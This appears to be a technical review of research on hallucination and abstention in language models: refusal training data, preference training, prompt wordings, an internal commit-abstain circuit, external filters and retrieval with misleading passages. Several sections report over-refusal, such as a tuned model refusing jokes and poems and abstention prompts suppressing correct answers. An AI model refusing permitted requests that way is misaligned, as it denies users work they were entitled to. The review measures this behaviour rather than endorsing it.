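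The model also refused requests that need no facts. On IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps. These refusals explain its entire 3.2-point drop on the test. Its general ability was otherwise hardly affected. The average over four tests of coding, maths, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9, and the 2.3-point drop in maths came from ordinary reasoning errors.

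The refused jokes come from the training data, where GPT-5 mini had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal. In seven cases it wrote a refusal without removing any claims, including for a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. In 114 of the 302 refusals, it had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals where nothing was removed, which would be easy but would catch only those seven. Checking by hand every refusal where little was removed would probably help more.

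Other methods deliberately train on abstentions. R-Tuning, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, teaches a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) measured the harm this kind of training can do when the prompt supplies a document. They took questions with matching passages and swapped some passages for related ones that lacked the answer. They tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to label each pair "Sufficient" or "Insufficient", then tested it on similar questions with a prompt that asked for an answer or "Not Provided".

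| Training | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Labelling only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| Labelling, plus ordinary questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Labelling, plus questions with extra instructions | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The gains and losses from labelling alone about cancelled out. If half the questions had no answer, the model's overall score would have fallen from 68.8% to 68.4%. Adding ordinary questions with answers restored most of the lost accuracy but left the model worse at abstaining than it was before any training.

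Li and colleagues argue that the tuned model had begun to ignore parts of the prompt. To correct this, they added a requirement, such as a word limit or a particular tense, to 300 ordinary questions and had GPT-4 write answers that met it. They also included training examples in which GPT-4 checks whether an answer has followed every instruction. Training on this data brought accuracy on answerable questions back to 79.7% and raised the other score to 93.0%.

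That is a large recovery for so few examples, but it depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked for an answer followed by a label, the same model identified only 66.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 84.0% for the model trained on labelling alone. The training and test questions also came from the same dataset, and the experiment doesn't show whether the remedy would work for closed-book questions.

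SEAL, another 2025 method, works at the level of single tokens. It adds a special rejection token, which the model can assign probability to during training when a target token is beyond its knowledge. An extra loss term discourages this when the model could have predicted the target correctly. When the model writes an answer, a high rejection probability counts against the current wording. In a rerun by Xu and colleagues, SEAL raised the average score on their document-based factual tests by 2.1 points for Qwen 3 8B, lowered it by 1.1 for Qwen 3 4B and made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

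### Data for one base model

Answers edited to match one model's knowledge may not suit another model. Qwen 3 4B doesn't associate dark matter with 85%, but another model might, and tuning that model on Qwen's version would needlessly remove a true and familiar claim from its training. The edited answers may also keep claims that Qwen has learned but the other model hasn't, which is more harmful.

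Becker and colleagues repeated the procedure for OLMo 3 7B, another open model. It knew 80.7% of the claims, close to Qwen's 79.4%, though not necessarily the same ones. After tuning on its own version of the data, OLMo's share of supported claims rose from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. Its refusals on biographies rose from 3 to 120. The method therefore works on a second model, though the gain on biographies was half as large as Qwen's. They didn't tune either model on the other's data, which would have shown directly how much it matters that the data match the model's knowledge.

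A method can also fail on a new model even when the data are prepared specifically for that model. Xu and colleagues ran NOVA's filter separately for three base models. It raised the average score on their factual tests by 0.3 points for Qwen 3 4B and 1.9 for Qwen 3 8B, but lowered it by 4.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama also became worse at following instructions and better at maths and coding, so the filter may have changed the mix of tasks as well as the familiarity of the facts. They had also replaced the model NOVA uses to score the quality of examples, so the original version might have done better.

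Preparing the Recall Rewrite data for Qwen cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per answer. More than half of the total paid for writing the questions. At that rate, the fees for a million answers would be about $12,700. The fees don't include the cost of generating about 400,000 replies with Qwen. A developer who changes base models can reuse the claims and questions, but has to collect new replies and pay again for checking them and rewriting the answers, which came to about $14 of the $44. UNIT-cut is cheaper to run because it only needs the probabilities that the base model assigns to the text.

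### Training on ranked pairs

All these methods teach the model to imitate a chosen answer. They can leave false claims out of the training data, but unlike ranked pairs of answers, they don't show the model that a false claim is worse than a true one. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built such pairs without human labels. They sampled several answers to each request, estimated how much of each was true, and paired the better answers with the worse. One version checked claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 replies from a base model, and used the share that agreed on the most common reply as a measure of truth.

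They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning usually used in preference training. For a request $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

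Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from that copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both fractions are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

Training Llama 2 7B on pairs ranked with Wikipedia cut false claims per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised true claims from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical questions, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and true ones rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5. Training on pairs ranked by agreement alone also reduced errors but lost a little correct information. None of the methods for editing answers reduced errors this much while adding so many true claims.

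However, these results come from an easier test. Tian and colleagues trained for one task at a time and tested biography writing on 59 well-known people, all with Wikipedia pages. The same method ranked the pairs and scored the results, though human checkers confirmed a large gain for the older Llama 1, from 58% of claims correct to 85%.

Helpfulness and accuracy conflict more on general instructions. Lin and colleagues found that training Llama 2 70B on pairs ranked for helpfulness raised false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, because the answers became longer. Training on pairs ranked only for accuracy lowered the figure to 23.9, but a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those from the helpfulness training only 41% of the time.

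The source of the answers also matters when training on ranked pairs. In the experiment with Llama 2 7B, pairs that ranked document-based biographies above the model's own lowered its FActScore to 23.5, while pairs made only from its own biographies raised it to 41.6. Ranking therefore does not avoid the problem of unfamiliar facts, because the preferred answer still has to be one the model could have produced from memory.

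A developer can train a model on edited answers first and ranked pairs afterwards. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether Recall Rewrite's gains last through such a second stage, but Lin and colleagues did for FLAME. They gave two versions of Llama 2 70B the same kind of training on pairs ranked for both helpfulness and accuracy. The version first tuned on human answers ended with 23.7 true and 30.3 false claims per biography. The version first tuned partly on its own answers ended with 25.9 true and 28.5 false, so some of the benefit survived.

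## Wording the prompt when the model answers from memory

Refusal data has to match the base model, so a developer who changes models has to prepare it again. A line in the prompt takes little effort to write and can be used with any model, so it is the obvious thing to try first. When the model answers from memory, however, the wording can only affect which facts the model recalls and how readily it abstains. It can't add knowledge. The table gives a template for each of six common wordings, as a library might use them for questions about books and authors.

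| Wording | Template | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | "Reply with the answer or with 'I don't know'." | Treat abstention as an acceptable reply |
| Description of when to abstain | "If the question assumes something false or leaves out a detail you need, point that out." | Recognise particular faults in a question |
| Threshold or penalty | "Answer only if you are over 75% sure. A mistake costs three points; a right answer earns one." | Estimate its chance of being right and compare it with a number |
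| Named source | "Answer according to Wikipedia." | Recall and repeat text from that source |
| Expert role | "You are an experienced reference librarian." | Write as such a person would |
| Plain order | "Do not make anything up." | Tell recall from invention |

### Permission to abstain

Telling a model what to reply when it abstains can make it abstain much more often. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short, answerable factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, saved at successive stages of training. When the prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%.

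Much of this was over-abstention. When Moon told the same models never to abstain, each got between 35% and 61% of the questions right. A model that answers 9% of the questions can't get more than 9% right, so the added line reduced the number of correct answers by at least 26 per hundred questions on average.

Other models hardly react to permission to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining. Their prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. Yet Moon cites a 2026 study, I-CALM, in which the coverage of a smaller Llama model collapsed when the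 prompt told it to say "I don't know". The studies used different questions and wordings, so they don't show that size explains the difference. Because responses vary this much, a developer has to measure coverage again for each model and wording.

A fixed reply lets a program count abstentions without a judge model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) requires the exact reply "IDK" and puts two worked examples in each threshold prompt.

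### Describing the questions that have no answer

A prompt that only permits the model to abstain doesn't specify when it should. A longer prompt can describe those cases, and the main evidence on such a prompt comes from AbstentionBench. To build it, Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17, and added three made from maths and science problems. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, including web searches, moral dilemmas and patients' medical questions. Some datasets supply a passage of text, so the benchmark doesn't only test answers from memory.

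A 2025 study tested whether 20 models would abstain from answering unanswerable questions. Their abstention recall, the share of those questions on which they abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, OLMo 7B replied that he began it in 1938. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and on 68% with 405 billion.

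| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 42% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

*Averages across the datasets.*

The first two rows suggest that tuning can make a model abstain more appropriately, but the improvement may not come from instruction tuning. Tülu 3 is a series of models tuned from the same Llama base models and released at each stage of tuning. In the 8-billion-weight version, supervised fine-tuning left recall at 43%, about the same as the base model's, and preference training then raised it to 53%. In the 70-billion-weight version, both stages raised recall, from 49% to 57% and then to 67%. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's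 sources, which may have inflated these gains.

DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 are reasoning models, trained to write out their working before the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The table shows falls of 20 and 28 points, so the 24% must mean percentage points. Relative to its original level, abstention fell by about a third.

Reasoning models often identify a problem with the question in their written reasoning but answer anyway. In one test, s1.1 was asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the question omitted the ladder's length. The model wrote several times that the length was missing, tried 5 metres and 6 metres, and then chose one of the options. Allowing s1.1 more tokens for reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training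 rewards definite answers, though they didn't test this. Later reasoning models don't necessarily behave the same way. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstains on SimpleQA.

To test whether a prompt could help, the researchers wrote a system prompt of about 300 words. It tells the model "don't provide a guess" when there is too little evidence, and asks it to reply "I don't know" instead. It also gives the model's knowledge cutoff date, says that the model has no personal opinions, and tells it to ask for clarification if a question is nonsensical, lacks detail or makes a false assumption. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, although the paper shows the size of the gains only in charts.

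Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the prompt did this without suppressing many warranted answers, because abstention precision barely fell, but precision is a weak check on that. Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 500 answerable questions and 350 of 500 unanswerable ones, which gives a precision of 95%. If a new prompt raises those numbers to 40 and 450, precision falls only to 92%, even though the model now abstains on twice as many answerable questions. The automatic judge could also see the label stating whether abstention was appropriate, which might have biased it towards marking abstentions as correct.

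The prompt also had an advantage in the test because the cases it describes closely match the kinds of question in the benchmark. A library that copies the prompt should expect it to help less on questions with other faults. The researchers tested all the instructions together, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

### Stating a threshold or a penalty

AbstentionBench's prompt deals mostly with faulty questions. For ordinary questions that the model may or may not be able to answer, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating how confident the model should be before it answers. Moon designed an experiment to distinguish whether models follow such a threshold from whether they abstain at all.

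Moon prompted the models to abstain when their chance of being right was below a given threshold, and stated the credit they would earn for abstaining. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. Some models abstained on a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

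To check whether the models were simply bad at estimating their own confidence, Moon gave them the estimate. In each prompt, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If that probability was 70%, the model should have answered at a threshold of 50% and abstained at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A model that followed the threshold but switched only gradually from answering to abstaining could score as low as 0.22, about six times their average. These small models therefore failed to apply the rule even when they were given the probability.

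Larger models respond more to a stated confidence threshold, but not accurately. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by never answering. Kumaran and colleagues asked models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and then give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model that followed the rule would hardly ever have abstained.

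Stated penalties have had similarly mixed results. Moon cites a 2025 study in which leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but less than the scoring justified, and a 2026 test, RiskEval, in which abstention hardly changed. In I-CALM, the credit for abstaining had far more effect than the penalty for errors. Another 2026 study found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. These results suggest that a number in the prompt works mainly as a reminder that abstaining is possible. Writing 90% instead of 75% is unlikely to make a system correspondingly more cautious, and it may have no effect on a small open model.

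### Naming a source or a role

The other wordings are meant to improve the answer itself. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) took questions that models answered from memory and added instructions to draw on Wikipedia. These instructions don't give the model access to Wikipedia, but the idea is that it may recall more of the Wikipedia text from its pre-training when the prompt mentions Wikipedia.

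To measure this, they asked the model for an explanation with each short answer and counted how many of the explanation's 25-character sequences appear word for word in Wikipedia. The table gives results for the version of ChatGPT available at the time.

| Added line | TriviaQA: right | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: found in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 32.9% | 32.8% |
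| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 78.8% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 76.6% | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 70.1% | 27.6% | 33.8% |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 73.2% | 30.2% | 33.0% |

The simplest wording raised accuracy by one or two points. The line that increased quoting most had no consistent effect on accuracy, and inviting a direct quotation lowered accuracy by more than five points on both tests. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gained more from the "only information" wording, giving about a fifth more correct answers on Natural Questions. Smaller models quoted as much as before or less.

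Quoting is linked to accuracy but may not cause it. Weller and colleagues checked 50 explanations in each of four bands of quoting score and found invented claims in 20% to 22% of those in the two lower bands, compared with 6% in the highest. They also found that models quote more about subjects that appear often in pre-training text. Models know those subjects better, which could explain some or all of the difference. A quotation can also be accurate but irrelevant. These experiments counted right answers but not abstentions, and the models are now more than three years old, so the small gains are a reason to test the wording rather than rely on it.

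Prompting guides often advise starting with an expert role, such as "You are an expert full-stack developer". Academic tests since 2023 have not found that roles consistently improve results. The "expert editor" line in the table lowered ChatGPT's score by 4.6 points on TriviaQA and 2.7 on Natural Questions. That line also expresses confidence in the answer before the model has given one, so the role may not have caused the drop. A role can still help set the tone or level of detail, but it gives the model no new facts and no reason to abstain when it lacks the answer. "You are an experienced reference librarian" could even discourage abstention, if librarians in the model's training text mostly find the answer.

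### Ordering the model not to make things up

A plain instruction not to invent anything doesn't specify what the model should write instead. If the model can't distinguish a date it recalls from one that only looks likely, it can't follow the instruction. AbstentionBench's prompt contains a similar instruction not to guess, but it also gives a reply to use and describes the cases for it, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the instruction alone.

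Weller and colleagues provide indirect evidence from prompts they wrote to reduce quoting. Telling ChatGPT not to use any information from Wikipedia lowered its quoting score on Natural Questions only from 32.8% to 32.0%, while telling it to use information from Reddit instead lowered the score to 26.5%. At least for that model, offering an alternative worked far better than forbidding something. "If you don't remember the date, write 'date unknown'" is therefore probably a better instruction than "Do not make up dates", but this too needs testing on the model in question.

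### How one line can switch a model to abstaining

The large effect of naming a reply makes more sense once one looks at how a reply begins. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, sorted the possible first tokens of a reply into those that start an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all the rest. From the raw scores that the model gives these tokens, they define a margin for each question $x$,

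$$\Delta(x)=z_{c}(x)-z_{a}(x),$$

where $z_{c}$ is the highest score among tokens that start an answer and $z_{a}$ is the highest among those that start an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, across ten models from five families with 3 to 14 billion weights.

Suppose an instruction that mentions "I abstain" raises $z_a$ by the same amount, $b$, on every question. The model will then answer only if the original margin was above $b$. With margins of 5, 3 and 1 on three questions, it answers all three without the instruction but only one if $b$ is 4, even though it has learned nothing about any of them. If $b$ depends on whether the prompt offers the reply and hardly at all on the stated threshold, the result would look like Moon's, with a jump in abstention that doesn't change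 with the threshold. This is an inference from two separate papers. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary the wording in their main experiments, and real instructions probably affect some questions more than others.

A shift of this kind also can't change which questions the model abstains on first, and that order separates answerable from unanswerable questions only fairly well. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a positive margin. Raising $b$ until the model abstained on all of them would also make it abstain on many questions it could have answered.

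### Evidence from changing the model's internals

The margins show that the model's scores correlate with whether a question has an answer, but not which parts of the model produce the decision. To find those parts, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every feed-forward layer and every attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer). Training adjusted the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, while a second pressure pushed all the gates open or all of them shut. The researchers kept the components whose gates resisted that pressure, a median of 5.2% of the total, and called them the commit-abstain circuit.

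Components that favour answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. The researchers therefore describe the model as building up a preference for an answer, which later components often fail to reverse. The order alone doesn't establish this, because it would look much the same if the later components were merely reacting to a decision already made.

The next tests changed the strength of the components directly. With the abstention components up to three times stronger, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but abstained on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. Even with the abstention components at a thousand times their normal strength, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. These results are evidence that the components influence whether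 the models answer or abstain.

Removing components gave less consistent results. Removing the abstention components switched 17.1% of cases from abstaining to answering, as expected. Removing the answering components switched 31.7% of cases to answering and only 3.4% to abstaining, although it should have made the models abstain more. The researchers explain that these components also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. If so, the name "answering component" is misleading for at least some of them.

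Kumaran and colleagues looked at confidence instead. They measured each model's confidence in its answer when it had no option to abstain, then gave it the option and fitted the equation

$$\Pr(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C\,\text{Conf}+\beta_D\,\text{Diff}).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, Conf is the model's confidence, and Diff is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. The coefficients $\beta$ are estimated from the data. Setting the expression in brackets to zero gives the confidence at which the model is as likely to answer as to abstain, $-(\beta_0+\beta_D\,\text{Diff})/\beta_C$. An instruction could therefore make a model more cautious by raising $\beta_0$, without changing its confidence. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternatives tested, such as the topic and form of the question, but this correlation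 alone doesn't show that low confidence causes the model to abstain.

They then intervened in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activity on 25 questions where it scored an answer far above abstaining and on 25 where it scored an answer only slightly above abstaining, and took the difference. Adding this pattern while the model processed other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. The pattern therefore affects abstention, but it is less certain that it represents confidence. Because the researchers chose the questions by comparing each answer's score with the score for abstaining, the pattern may partly represent a tendency to answer, regardless of the model's confidence in the answer.

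Familiarity with a name may be another signal. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found circuits for recognising people and things, and found that models invent answers when these circuits misfire. This could explain why a model supplies a birthday for somebody it has read about but whose birthday it never learned. The commit-abstain experiments don't test this, since they cover only questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the passage. They leave out the errors that most users of a closed-book system will meet, which are wrong answers to questions that do have an answer.

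Reading the circuit is already useful, even without a full explanation of it. A small classifier trained on its activity correctly judged whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. As in the experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues, the models contained information that they didn't fully use in their replies.

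### A threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow a confidence threshold in the prompt, the program that calls it can apply one. The model always answers, a separate method estimates how likely each answer is to be right, and the program withholds any answer whose estimate is below the threshold. Changing the threshold changes coverage without retraining.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared this arrangement with training the model to abstain. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and three closed-book tests. To make the error rates comparable, they set the external threshold to match the coverage of each trained model. With coverage $c$, the error rate among answered questions is

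$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original error rate when the model answers every question. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 250 answers, of which 200 are wrong. That leaves 200 errors in 750 answers, an error rate of 26.7%. If training also corrects a net 45 answers, 155 errors remain, and the rate falls to 20.7%. The formula separates the effect of these corrections from any gain in choosing what to withhold.

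| Method that trains the model to abstain | Error rate | Original model with filter | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

*Averages for three models on three tests, at the same coverage within each row. The filter is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity.*

R-Tuning, which trains on refusals, did worse than its starting model with a filter. TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, did better than its starting model. However, when the filter was based on disagreement among several sampled answers, it worked as well as TruthRL for selecting which questions to withhold. In both cases, the original model had got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong. TruthRL's advantage came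 from giving more right answers.

That is why Zhang and colleagues recommend training only for accuracy and leaving abstention to the filter. Over three versions of TruthRL, this lowered the error rate by an average of 1.5 points, but all of that gain came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the method was 0.3 points worse. Its more dependable advantage is that users can set the filter's coverage to any level. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

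The study didn't compare these methods with a prompt, so it can't show that a prompt works better than refusal data. It does weaken the case for preparing refusal data, because training on that data leaves the model with a fixed coverage, and the error rate was no lower than with a filter on the original model. Training a model to follow stated thresholds may not help either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two, but the model didn't follow new ones consistently and stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line.

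A developer who can only edit the prompt can reasonably start by specifying the abstention reply, describing the faulty questions that users actually ask, and leaving out the percentage. A developer who can also run code around the model has more control with a filter that withholds answers. The prompt should then ask for the model's best answer every time, because the filter can't restore an answer that the prompt has suppressed.

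A filter also has drawbacks. Sampling several answers multiplies the computation, and a classifier requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The filter's threshold may also suit only the questions used to set it. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct, converted the replies into probabilities using TriviaQA, and applied the result to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, this method scored worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

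## Wording the prompt when documents are supplied

When the prompt includes documents, the model can look up a fact, such as who wrote a book, in a catalogue entry instead of recalling it. But it must keep to that entry and notice when the entry doesn't answer the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection and pastes the results into the prompt. Developers of these systems usually add an instruction like "Answer only from the passages below. If they don't contain enough information, say so."

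That instruction has to handle both missing and incorrect evidence. If the search finds nothing about the book, the model can detect this from the passages. But if a passage names the wrong author, the evidence looks complete, and closer reading won't reveal the error.

### Four versions of the evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested these problems separately with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two Wikipedia passages. Each question comes with four different sets of five passages:

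- good: passages that support the correct answer fill all five places, with repeats where necessary;
- degraded: supporting passages fill three places, and related passages without the answer fill the other two;
- missing: all five passages are related to the question but lack the answer;
- misleading: one supporting passage now gives a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". The original passage is about Tami Lynn, a singer from New Orleans, and the misleading version names Anne Archer instead. Only 532 questions allowed a clean replacement of this kind. Setiawan checked 200 by hand and found 26 that made no sense, such as a conflict between Indonesia and a brewery, but leaving these out made the models' results slightly worse.

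The three models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion weights. They should answer when the passages are good or degraded and abstain when the evidence is missing or misleading. The table shows how often they answered under five policies.

| Policy | Good | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | 91.7% | 6% | 58.2% |
| Add a rule to abstain if the passages are insufficient | 79.3% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
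| Add step-by-step reasoning about sufficiency | 78.5% | 0% | 37.8% |
| Use the abstention rule, then compare the answer with the model's memory | 33.4% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Use the abstention rule, then look for passages that contradict the model's memory | 54.7% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

*Share of questions answered, averaged over three models and two question sets. "Missing" is computed from the results for each model.*

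### What the abstention rule gained and lost

With the rule, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted name, and 3% were correct.

The rule also made the models abstain on some questions with good passages. Across the three models, 378 answers became abstentions, and 173 of those answers (45.8%) had been correct. The other 205 didn't exactly match the reference answer, but only 71 had no words in common with it, so some were probably correct but worded differently. Without the rule, 56.9% of the answers to questions with good passages were correct, so the answers it removed were only slightly worse than average. Under the penalty scoring described earlier, removing them raises the total only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than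 about 0.85 points.

The averages hide large differences between the models.

| Model | Question set | Good passages | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Natural Questions | 89.0% → 56.2% | 81.7% → 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | HotpotQA | 85.4% → 63.0% | 30.9% → 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 94.4% → 89.4% | 82.7% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 97.2% → 89.2% | 47.0% → 27.9% |
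| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 92.0% → 90.8% | 79.2% → 71.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 92.2% → 87.0% | 27.9% → 19.4% |

*Share of questions answered, without and with the abstention rule.*

Phi accounts for about three-quarters of the lost answers. On Natural Questions, its answer rate fell by 33 points with good passages and 39 points with misleading ones, so it mostly became less likely to answer regardless of passage quality. Llama and Qwen kept most of their answers on that dataset, including most of the false ones.

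All three models answered far fewer misleading questions on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in HotpotQA disturbs the chain of facts, which makes the error easier to notice. A simpler explanation is that the model is also missing part of the evidence, which is a good reason to abstain. A HotpotQA question needs two supporting passages, but the misleading set contains only an altered version of one, plus four passages from outside the supporting set. Natural Questions is a cleaner test of how models handle a false passage. Even with the rule, the models answered an average of 63% of its misleading questions.

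### The answer format already offered "abstain"

Setiawan describes the first policy as having no abstention cue, but every prompt ended with a required answer format whose first field had to be either "answer" or "abstain". Software forced each reply into that format, so the models had to pick one.

This may explain why the models abstained on about 94% of the questions with missing evidence before Setiawan added any rule. In the experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues, Flan-T5 abstained on only about 3% of unanswerable questions when the prompt didn't mention the option of abstaining. The models and questions differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the format. Still, the fall from 58.2% to 41.6% measures only the rule's effect in a format that already offers abstention. The effect might be larger in a prompt without such a format, but GRAB-RAG can't show how much larger.

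The format also affects the policy with reasoning, whose prompt told the models to analyse the passages before deciding. The format put the decision first, so the models had to choose between answering and abstaining before writing any reasoning. The 37.8% result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning before a decision. The small improvement over the plain rule also came entirely from Phi, while the average for the other two models got slightly worse.

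*RefusalBench* tested a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Allowing it up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy at refusing flawed questions by less than one percentage point.

### Why sufficiency can't reveal a false passage

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

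Joren and colleagues deliberately left the correct answer out of this definition, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare with. They explicitly allow a sufficient context to contain an incorrect answer. The passages about Tami Lynn and Anne Archer therefore both count as sufficient. They have the same form and answer the same question, and only outside information can show which is true.

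A model that followed the abstention rule perfectly would answer "Anne Archer", which is false but supported by the passage. The instruction to use only the passages makes this error harder to avoid, because the model must then disregard anything it remembers about the real singer. GRAB-RAG counts the answer as a failure, though none of the three single-step prompts includes an instruction to judge whether the passages are true.

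Under the definition, passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless something in them resolves the conflict, so a model can in principle detect the problem by reading them. The hardest case for a sufficiency test is a false passage that no other passage contradicts.

### Checking the passage against memory

The last two policies in GRAB-RAG also use the model's memory by asking it the same question again without the passages. In one version, the program abstains if the two answers differ. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the program keeps the answer based on the passages.

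This cut answers to misleading questions to 13.3%, but the models then answered only 33.4% of the questions with good passages. They lost half of the correct answers they had given under the abstention rule. On the questions with a misleading version, the models' memory was right only 12% of the time, so a disagreement usually meant the memory was wrong. In HotpotQA, the same answer can also take several forms, which the comparison may treat as a conflict.

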